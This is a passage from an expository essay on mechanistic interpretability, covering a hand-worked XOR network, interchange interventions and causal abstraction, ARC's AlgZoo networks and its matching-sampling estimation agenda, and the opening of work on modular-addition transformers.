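# Reverse-engineering trained neural networks, and the number of algorithms that could explain them

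## What it means to reverse-engineer a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is research into how a trained neural network gets from its inputs to its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, an early researcher in the field, between this work and reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. All of the machine code is available, but it lacks the names and structure that made the program intelligible to its programmer.

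Reverse-engineering a neural network differs in one way from reverse-engineering a compiled program, because no programmer wrote the network's algorithm. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design only the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. So there is no original source code to recover, and no guarantee that only one readable program fits the network.

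A researcher who has a trained network on a computer can, in principle, read every number in it, compute its output for any input, change any internal value and repeat the experiment exactly. Even with this access, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, networks remain hard to understand. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Researchers know essentially everything about a neural network's implementation, which comes down to matrix multiplications, but often very little about its algorithm.

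### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function to get its activation. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as the simplest such function and perhaps the most common. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The units form layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The forward pass computes these activations in order, from input to output.

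Training sets the network's weights and biases (from here on, "weights" covers both), which then stay the same for every input. Activations are computed each time the network runs and depend on the input.

A network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden units between input and output is small enough to check by hand:

h1 = ReLU(x + y)

h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

This network comes from a 2016 textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville. Cinar and Gaussier (2020) reproduce it in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, and Kang gives the same weights in *Deep Feedforward Networks*. Its weights were specified rather than learned, so it is a poor guide to what training produces, but it is useful for trying out definitions. It behaves as follows on the four possible pairs of binary inputs.

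| Input (x, y) | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1. This is the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or".

### What input-output testing can and cannot tell

Input-output testing examines only the outputs a network gives for chosen inputs. Four tests fully establish the XOR network's behaviour on binary inputs. But a network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so any real test covers only a sample, and a claim about the rest is an extrapolation.

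Even a complete table leaves the algorithm open. Consider two short programs:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The two formulas for XOR have the same truth table, so no input can make their outputs differ. They differ only in their intermediate values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, listed the formulas for XOR that use AND, OR and negation in at most three levels, and found 56.

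The network's behaviour doesn't determine its weights either. Jurafsky and Martin note that infinitely many sets of weights make a single unit compute AND, or OR. The same is true of the XOR network. For example, doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves every output unchanged.

If two such programs always give the same outputs, the difference between them probably doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer on four known inputs. It matters more when the tests are incomplete, because the algorithm is then used to predict what the network will do on untested inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

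Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's intermediate activations. Both of the programs above are behaviourally faithful to the XOR network, but checking whether either is explanatorily faithful requires examining those activations.

### Three degrees of access

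A researcher can read the weights, record activations on chosen inputs, or change activations while the network runs.

Sometimes the weights alone are enough to work out what a network computes. In the XOR network, both hidden units depend on x and y only through their sum, s. Working through the formulas shows that the output is 0 when s is at most 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. This holds for all real x and y, so we can tell without running the network that the input (3, 0) gives −1, which tests on binary inputs would not have revealed.

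Trained weights are rarely so easy to read. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the right answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. The researchers wrote weights by hand that carry out this algorithm. They also considered a network of the same form that learned the task through training, and report that looking at its weights gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Searching for a new coordinate system for the hidden activations, in effect a rotation, did reveal the algorithm.

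Recording activations adds evidence about what the network computes on particular inputs. In the table for the XOR network, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this merger lets the output unit separate the cases. It also counts against one of the two programs, (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), which needs an intermediate value that differs between (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hidden layer contains no such value.

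But recordings show only which values vary together. On all four inputs, h1 equals the number of ones, so someone might propose that the network stores the count in h1 and answers 1 when the count is exactly one. Every recorded value agrees with this. We can test the proposal with an intervention, which sets an internal state to a chosen value during the run. If we force h1 to 2 on the input (1, 0), the proposal implies an output of 0, because the stored count is no longer one. The network outputs 2 instead, so h1 alone does not determine the output in the way proposed.

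Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it, and their observational group includes analyses of both weights and activations. The distinction between weights and activations matters because only an analysis of the weights can be done without inputs. Most methods called "mechanistic" still run the network on inputs. In activation patching, for instance, the researcher copies an activation from one run into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) groups activation patching with path patching and causal tracing as methods that share one interventional logic, and places interchange interventions, which have a central role below, in a closely related line of work. These methods don't infer the algorithm from outputs alone, but they all need inputs, so their results depend on which inputs the researcher picks.

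### The "what" and the "where"

The claim that the XOR network computes "OR and not AND" describes its behaviour, and it describes a mechanism only once a researcher specifies which internal state represents the OR and which represents the AND. Méloux and colleagues therefore split an explanation into a "what", the high-level algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. A mapping links the two by assigning a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm and translating the group's activations into values of that variable. Much of the literature calls this mapping an alignment. According to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), an algorithm can be called a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a particular alignment.

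Here are two explanations of the XOR network that both use its two hidden units.

The Boolean reading is "OR and not AND". The variable OR is false when h1 is 0 and true when h1 is 1 or 2. The variable AND is false when h2 is 0 and true when h2 is 1.

In the counting interpretation, the network counts the ones and subtracts two if both inputs are on. The count is h1, and h2 is a flag that equals 1 when both inputs are on.

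Both mappings meet Méloux and colleagues' consistency requirement. Running part of the network and then translating its state gives the same value as translating first and then running the corresponding part of the algorithm. On the input (1, 1), for example, h1 is 2, which translates to "true", and (1 OR 1) is also true.

The two readings discard different amounts of detail. Geiger and colleagues show that any mapping of this kind breaks down into three operations: dropping some of the network's variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. The Boolean reading merges the values 1 and 2 of h1. The counting reading merges nothing on these inputs. It is the network's own formula with labels attached, which makes it accurate but less of an explanation. A list of all the weights of a large network would also be accurate, but it would not help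 anyone understand the network.

There are two orders in which to look for an explanation, and Méloux and colleagues name them where-then-what and what-then-where.

In the where-then-what order, the researcher first looks for a circuit and then interprets its parts. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that leads from inputs to outputs and reproduces the behaviour of interest. Researchers usually score it by its circuit error, the proportion of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different outputs. To compute this, they ablate everything outside the circuit, which means removing each component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average.

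In the XOR network, an output above one half counts as 1 and anything else counts as 0. Setting h2 to zero leaves the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the remaining circuit computes OR. It is wrong only on (1, 1), so its circuit error is 1/4. Setting h1 to zero instead gives 0 on every input after the cut-off, for a circuit error of 1/2. The choice of ablation can matter even in a network this small. Fixing h2 at 1/4, its average over the four inputs, puts the outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) exactly at the cut-off.

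Circuit error compares only outputs, so it can show that a part of the network is sufficient for a behaviour but not which algorithm that part runs.

In the what-then-where order, the researcher starts from a candidate algorithm and searches the network for states that could represent its variables. Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing candidates; earlier work proposed a few by hand. Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between identifying the roles of given components and identifying components for given roles. They reserve the term "reverse engineering" for work that starts from components, and describe it as a cycle in which researchers decompose the network, form hypotheses about what the parts do, test them, and go back if the hypotheses fail.

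### Interchange interventions

The standard test in the what-then-where order is the interchange intervention. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the network on the source and record the state that is supposed to carry a variable.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that state with the recorded value.
3. Do the same in the algorithm, with the corresponding variable.
4. Compare the two outputs.

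If every such intervention has matching effects in the network and the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that mapping. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures the degree of match as the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues define it over all pairs of base and source inputs. With two binary inputs, there are four possible bases and four possible sources, so each variable has 16 pairs.

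If the base input is (1, 0) and the source input is (1, 1), swapping h2 keeps h1 = 1 from the base run and takes h2 = 1 from the source run, so the output is 1 − 2 = −1.

The counting reading also gives −1, since it subtracts two from a count of one. In the Boolean reading, OR and AND are both true, so "OR and not AND" is false, or 0. The two readings therefore give different raw numbers, but they agree if any output above one half counts as 1 and everything else as 0.

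The next table extends this to all 16 pairs. It includes two versions of the earlier failed proposal that the network answers 1 when the count is exactly one. One version places the count in h1 alone, and the other places it in h1 and h2 taken together as one state.

| Reading | State swapped | Agreement on raw outputs | Agreement after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the ones, subtract two if both are on | h1 or h2 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
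| OR and not AND | h1 or h2 | 10 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Is the count exactly one? | h1 alone | 10 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Is the count exactly one? | h1 and h2 together | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

With the cut-off, three different algorithms score perfectly on a network of two hidden units. Without it, the Boolean reading no longer does. The "exactly one" algorithm passes or fails depending on which part of the network the researcher maps it to. When the mapping treats the whole hidden layer as one variable, the test is very easy to pass, because each swap replaces everything the output unit receives and the network gives the answer for the source input.

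The cut-off used in the Boolean reading is an ordinary part of a mapping, which has to translate outputs as well as hidden states. In the hierarchical equality example of Geiger and colleagues, the network produces two numbers, and the mapping translates them as "true" when one is larger than the other. How finely to translate outputs depends on what the explanation is for. The difference between −1 and 0 matters to someone who wants to predict the number itself, but not to someone who only wants to know which answer the network will give.

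A small change to the network, like a change to the test, can affect which readings the test can tell apart. Jurafsky and Martin also put a ReLU on the output unit, which would turn the −1 into 0, so the swap above could no longer separate the Boolean reading from the counting one. The opposite swap still would. With (1, 1) as the base input and h2 taken from (1, 0), the output is 2, whereas the Boolean reading gives 1.

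The choice of interventions matters as much as the comparison of outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction leaves open which interventions to evaluate. When h2 is the state in question, for example, the Boolean reading agrees with the network on 10 of 16 pairs. In those ten pairs, base and source have the same value of h2, so the swap changes nothing. In the other six, the swap does change something, and the Boolean reading fails every time. The IIA of 0.625 therefore provides no evidence beyond the network's ordinary behaviour, even though it looks like partial support. Geiger and colleagues note the limiting case, in which base and source are always the same input and IIA reduces to input-output accuracy.

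For small problems, a researcher can try every combination of base and source inputs. The hierarchical equality task with three shapes has 81 inputs, giving 6,561 pairs of a base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The handwritten network matched its algorithm on all of them. For larger networks, researchers estimate IIA from randomly sampled inputs, and the estimate depends on how they sample.

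A sceptic could also object that the −1 test puts the XOR network in a state it never enters, which an explanation shouldn't have to cover. In this network h2 always equals ReLU(h1 − 1), so no input, binary or not, produces h1 = 1 together with h2 = 1. A fair reply is that because h2 is fixed once h1 is known, ordinary runs can never show what each unit contributes separately, and the purpose of intervening is to separate them. I don't think this reply settles the worry in general. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism at work, while Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanations were still useful for prediction and manipulation.

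The discussion so far has assigned variables to whole neurons, which often fails because a network can store a quantity across several neurons. Geiger and colleagues construct a case in which two units hold two binary values in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit carries either value alone, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both. A distributed interchange intervention handles such cases by rotating the activations, swapping values in the new coordinates and rotating back.

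Each such extension gives the researcher more mappings to choose from, and so more ways for an algorithm to pass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links the choice of which mappings to allow to the question of what counts as a representation inside a system. With no restriction on the mapping, any algorithm can be fitted to any network under certain assumptions. Even with mappings limited to groups of neurons, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations with perfect scores in networks barely larger than the one above.

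## Small networks explained from their weights alone

A few lines of algebra were enough to work out the XOR network's algorithm from its weights, but people had chosen those weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety, has tried to do the same for networks whose weights came from training. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but failed to understand it fully.

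ARC chose such small networks because it thinks the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. The best-known precedent for full understanding of this kind is the work on networks that do modular addition, which the next section covers.

### The networks and how they run

ARC describes three of the networks in detail. All three have the same task, which is to give the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They are recurrent networks, meaning that they read a sequence one number at a time and update their hidden activations after each number. A network with d hidden neurons that reads n numbers has three sets of weights:

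- u, the d weights from the current number to the hidden neurons
- W, a d-by-d grid of weights from the hidden neurons' previous activations to their next ones
- V, an n-by-d grid of weights from the hidden neurons to the outputs

All hidden activations start at zero. The network then computes

h(t+1) = ReLU(W·h(t) + u·x(t)), for t = 0, 1, …, n − 1

outputs = V·h(n)

The network outputs n scores, one for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest score. It has no biases. It applies the same u and W at every step, so reading ten numbers is like passing through ten layers that share their weights. Each network has d + d² + nd weights, which is 10 for the smallest (d = 2, n = 2), 32 for the next (d = 4, n = 3) and 432 for the largest (d = 16, n = 10). ARC wants to explain why each network is accurate on numbers drawn independently from a standard Gaussian.

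### Ten parameters

With two numbers, x0 and x1, the second-largest is the smaller one. The trained network gets this wrong about once in 13,000 tries.

ARC's first step is to rescale the weights into and out of each hidden neuron, which leaves the outputs unchanged, as in the XOR network. This turns u into (+1, −1) and gives an exactly equivalent network that is easier to read. Its hidden-to-hidden weights have this pattern:

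| | from neuron A | from neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| to neuron A | −p | q |
| to neuron B | r | −s |

Here p and s lie between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. The output weights also have a pattern of signs, so that neuron A raises the score for position 0 and lowers it for position 1, and neuron B does the reverse.

These signs and sizes already settle most of the network's behaviour. Suppose x0 is positive. After the first number, neuron A holds x0 and neuron B holds 0. After the second number,

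A = ReLU(x1 − p·x0)

B = ReLU(r·x0 − x1)

If x1 is larger than r·x0, only A is active and the network outputs "position 0", which is correct because x0 is the smaller number. If x1 is less than p·x0, only B is active and the network outputs "position 1", which is also correct. Both neurons are active when x1 is between p·x0 and r·x0. The same reasoning works for negative x0, with q and s replacing p and r.

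The plane of all pairs (x0, x1) therefore divides into six wedges that meet at the origin. The answer depends on the difference between the two scores, which within each wedge is a linear function, a0·x0 − a1·x1, with both coefficients positive. In four of the wedges, only one neuron is active and the answer is always right. The line x0 = x1, where the correct answer switches, runs through the other two wedges. In those wedges, the network is always right only if a0 and a1 are equal.

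In the trained network they are equal to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹). The line where the network changes its answer therefore tilts slightly away from x0 = x1, and the network errs on pairs that fall between the two lines. These pairs lie in two wedges, each about 1/4,096 of a radian wide, which together span 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full circle's 2π. Pairs of standard Gaussian numbers point in every direction equally often, so the error rate should be 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. ARC reports that this is very close to the measured rate.

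The analysis also shows how to improve the network. With p, q, r and s all set to 1 and the output weights set to 1 or −1, the hidden neurons end up holding ReLU(x1 − x0) and ReLU(x0 − x1). The network then subtracts one number from the other and answers according to the sign, with 100% accuracy. The trained network uses an approximate version of this procedure.

This argument covers every pair of real numbers, so unlike the interchange interventions of the previous section, it doesn't depend on which inputs a researcher picks.

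### Scoring an explanation

Besides checking the algebra, the deduced error rate matters to ARC because it thinks explaining a trained network amounts to estimating the network's performance mechanistically. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling means running the network on some inputs and assuming that the rest are similar.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n binary inputs. Suppose a rough argument from the network's structure gives an estimated average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. With no further information about the structure, a mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because the outputs on those hundred inputs are known but there is no reason to think the other inputs behave similarly. A mechanistic estimator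 may therefore run the network but not extrapolate from the runs. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" beyond this.

A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, if a network chooses between ten options, someone could deduce an accuracy of 10% without looking at the network. ARC uses two methods to judge how good an estimate is.

One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The error is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the true value. A handful of operations determined the 10-parameter network's accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of samples to do the same. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC averages the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights. Averaging over networks trained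 from different random seeds would be better, but it takes more computation.

The other method, surprise accounting, measures coincidences in bits. Checking the sign of a weight adds one bit, the same as correctly calling a fair coin flip, and finding two numbers equal to within one part in 2¹¹ adds about 11 bits. The total is the surprise within the explanation plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. ARC's tally for the 10-parameter network follows.

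| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale to an equivalent network | 0 |
| Check the signs of 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 hidden-to-hidden weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Deduce the form of the piecewise linear function | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 outer wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients nearly match in the 2 wedges around x0 = x1 | about 22 |
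| Surprise left in the accuracy itself | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

Rescaling and deduction cost nothing because they would work the same way whatever the weights were.

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization that went into selecting the network. Training selects one set of weights from a great many, and this selection can account for only a limited number of coincidences. If an explanation relies on more coincidences than that, it has probably missed something that connects them. For the 10-parameter network, ARC judges that 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization, since training probably had to tune the coefficients in the two middle wedges until they almost agreed.

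That "plausibly" leaves room for doubt because ARC did not measure the bits of optimization. It has only an upper bound, the number of bits the weights take up, which would be 320 for ten weights stored at 32 bits each. The tally also depends on what one chooses to count. For example, the four comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the size checks already counted in the second row, so a stricter count would be about 36. Neither point undermines the explanation of this network, since every step can be inspected, but both would make it harder to say whether a borderline case qualifies.

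### Thirty-two parameters, then 432

ARC calls its analysis of the 10-parameter network "brute force" because it checked the linear pieces one by one. This approach soon fails for deeper networks, since the number of pieces grows exponentially with depth and each needs its own check, which pushes the surprise above the number of bits in the weights. The smallest network applies four ReLUs each time it runs, so there are 16 combinations of active and inactive neurons, of which six occur. The largest applies 160, so there are 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most can't occur, but too many remain to check individually.

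The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC would not accept a purely brute-force explanation for a network this deep, so it used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of separate checks. This produced two mechanistic estimates of the accuracy, which use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it says this is less clear than in the smaller case. ARC again used its analysis to build a better network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

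For the 432-parameter network, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time, ARC looked for meaningful quantities in the hidden activations. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turn out to receive almost nothing from the other hidden neurons. To a good approximation, their update rule is:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Together they keep a running maximum. If their sum is the largest number so far, then neuron 4 picks up the amount by which the new number exceeds it, or 0 if it doesn't, and neuron 2 takes over the old maximum. The new sum is again the largest number so far. (The sum starts at 0, so negative numbers never enter it.)

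Neurons 6 and 7 take input from this pair. Neuron 7 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4 − x), the amount by which the latest number is below the running maximum. Neuron 6 becomes ReLU(neuron 2 − x), which makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest one. The sequence 1, 3, 2 illustrates all four neurons.

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
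| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the last step, neuron 7 is positive, so 2 is not the largest number. Neuron 6 is zero, so 2 would be the largest if the 3 were left out. Together, these mean that 2 is the second-largest number and the 3 before it is the largest.

Neuron 1 continues the pattern by ignoring the number two places before the latest. ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They suit the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC generalised the idea by hand-building a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

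ARC gives three reasons why the analysis stalled here. Most of the eleven remaining neurons are more densely connected than the five it had explained, which have few strong connections. ARC also could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. Finally, all the formulas above are approximations, and ARC did not track their errors, which matter more as the neurons get more complex.

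The second problem is the gap between "what" and "where" described in the previous section. ARC has an algorithm that solves the task better than the trained network does, but it has no mapping from the algorithm to most of the network. The two can't correspond neuron for neuron, since one has 22 hidden neurons and the other has 16. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the accuracy. The post ends with a challenge to produce an estimate that matches the error of random sampling for the same compute.

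Readers who replied to the post made some progress. One found that a linear formula closely fits the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the hidden layer (R² = 0.992). The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This reader had not examined ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

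Another reader, Keane, sorted the neurons into "comparators", "wave neurons", "bridge neurons" and a few special cases, and agreed with ARC that neuron 7 compares the latest number with the running maximum. Keane also found that ablating almost any neuron badly hurts accuracy, so the eleven that ARC left unexplained must matter too. Setting all the inputs except the two largest to zero raised accuracy to 100%, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Keane also described how the output weights convert the hidden activations into the second-largest number's position. Someone in the thread asked whether this could become a mechanistic estimate, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied that it was getting close, then worked out which ReLUs are active in each situation and combined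 the steps into a single linear operation. No later post listed on ARC's blog announces a solution.

The 10-parameter network shows that a complete explanation of trained weights can exist and that people can find it. ARC looked closely at only three networks, all from the task family it had studied longest, so its results don't show how often this happens. Another task or architecture might have been easier or harder. The results also don't show how large a network can be and still be explained this way, because ARC made no comparable effort on networks between 32 and 432 parameters, and its failure at 432 may be due as much to current methods as to the network.

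ARC concludes that because large language models can easily perform the tasks in AlgZoo, anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should be able to understand these networks first. That seems right, but it doesn't apply to partial explanations of large models, and researchers disagree about whether anyone needs more than those.

### The matching-sampling conjecture

ARC would regard an estimate that competes with sampling on the 432-parameter network as a major research breakthrough. It thinks such estimates exist, for this network and in general, and calls the claim the matching sampling principle. In outline, the principle is that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation to feed into it, such that:

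- the explanation is at most about as long as the list of weights
- for any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² random inputs
- its squared error is no greater than the error expected from those 1/ε² samples
- the estimator is mechanistic

This has a loophole, because the "explanation" could just state the right answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, called the context, and requiring accurate estimates on average over randomly chosen contexts. A short explanation can't list the answers for every context.

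*Competing with sampling* argues for the principle with a circuit that has 100 binary inputs. Its average output is about 0.49, but a naive calculation gives 0.5. Sampling would detect the difference after about 10,000 runs. ARC's intuition is that a gap too large to be chance must have a structural cause, which an explanation can point out. Perhaps several gates reuse the same inputs, making their outputs correlated. Or perhaps only the first ten inputs affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation identifies those ten inputs, and the estimator checks all 1,024 combinations.

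The second case also shows why ARC claims only to match sampling. With time for just 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and must assume even odds for the rest, so it does only slightly better than a sampler. It should gain more over sampling when there is more structure to use. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can estimate each chance separately, using about 3 million samples in all, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs. ARC ultimately wants to use the method to estimate the probability of rare catastrophic behaviour.

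Knowing that an explanation exists is of little use without a way to find it, so ARC also states a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm tracks the training process and builds the explanation as the network learns. This algorithm should take about as long to run as training does.

This goal differs from that of most interpretability researchers. ARC expects the explanations will often be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people, and that only the estimator will use them. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". The summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

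Such a definition has an advantage: it replaces a vague question about understanding with a measurable one. But it doesn't identify a single algorithm as the one the network runs. Two explanations that give equally accurate estimates with the same amount of computation would score the same, even if they described the network very differently.

### Estimates for other networks

So far the best results are for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks like the XOR example. The task is to use the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs.

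The method estimates a network's average output without running the network on any input. It describes the distribution of activations at each layer with summary statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly, and calculates how each weight matrix and activation function changes them, layer by layer. The first-order cumulants of the last layer give the average output. Tracking higher orders takes more computation and, in wide networks, gives a more accurate estimate.

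For networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling that used the same amount of computation by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues also proved that, at any fixed depth and for small enough error tolerances, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, whereas the main experiments used ReLU.

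The method did especially well on rare events. In one test, using about as much compute as drawing 5,700 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a relative error under 30%. Sampling with the same compute is less accurate than guessing zero.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimates that are competitive with sampling on several other random problems, such as approximating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

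None of this work reverse-engineers a network, because random weights contain no learned algorithm. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with training as the inductive step, and predicts that the inductive step will be much harder. The AlgZoo networks also suit the method poorly because they are narrow, with at most 16 hidden neurons in the three cases above, and two of those three are recurrent over three steps or more. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than random MLPs, because reusing the same weights at every step makes interesting structure more likely to arise by chance.

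Depth remains a problem for random networks too. In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on the algorithms. The announcement says that good estimates for trained networks are hard to produce "even for tiny models". AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the size of the first-phase networks as 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. *Predicting a network without running*, by the entrant jamesrahenry, reports that carefully designed sampling beat purely analytic methods at that size. Across a range of shapes, jamesrahenry found that analytic methods stayed ahead up to a depth of about 24 layers at width 64 and beyond 48 layers at width 1,024. If this is right, the second phase should favour analytic methods, because its networks are 1,024 wide and 16 deep.

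This evidence is limited because it comes from one participant and the entrants who chose to publish. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

ARC has reported substantial progress on trained networks in one narrow case, an MLP with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and training soon makes the weights less random.

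According to a reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an estimator for random networks can work without an explanation, but one for a highly structured network needs an explanation that supplies the structure. ARC does not yet know how to find that structure in general or how to write it down. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by an ARC researcher who speaks only for himself, says that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

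## Rival explanations of networks that do modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. When the total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus, it starts again from zero, so 8 + 5 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. Since 2023, researchers have published at least six explanations of how small networks do this task or close relatives of it. In three of the papers, they claimed a complete reverse engineering. Later work revealed gaps in all three, even though the conditions for reverse engineering were very good. The mathematics of the task is old, most of the networks have a single hidden layer, and a computer can try every possible input.

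### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. A transformer first converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, its embedding. An attention step then mixes the lists from different positions, in proportions that depend on the input, and a layer of ordinary neurons follows (here 512, with ReLU). The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues looked for the network's algorithm to explain this delay, which researchers call grokking.

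On their account, the network does the following:

1. It turns a into an angle, w·a, and stores the angle's cosine and sine. It does the same for b.
2. It combines these four numbers into the cosine and sine of w(a + b).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is called the frequency. Step 2 uses two identities from school trigonometry:

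cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is a turn of 30°, so 8 and 5 become 240° and 150°. The identities give

cosine: (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(0.5) = 0.866

sine: (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.5

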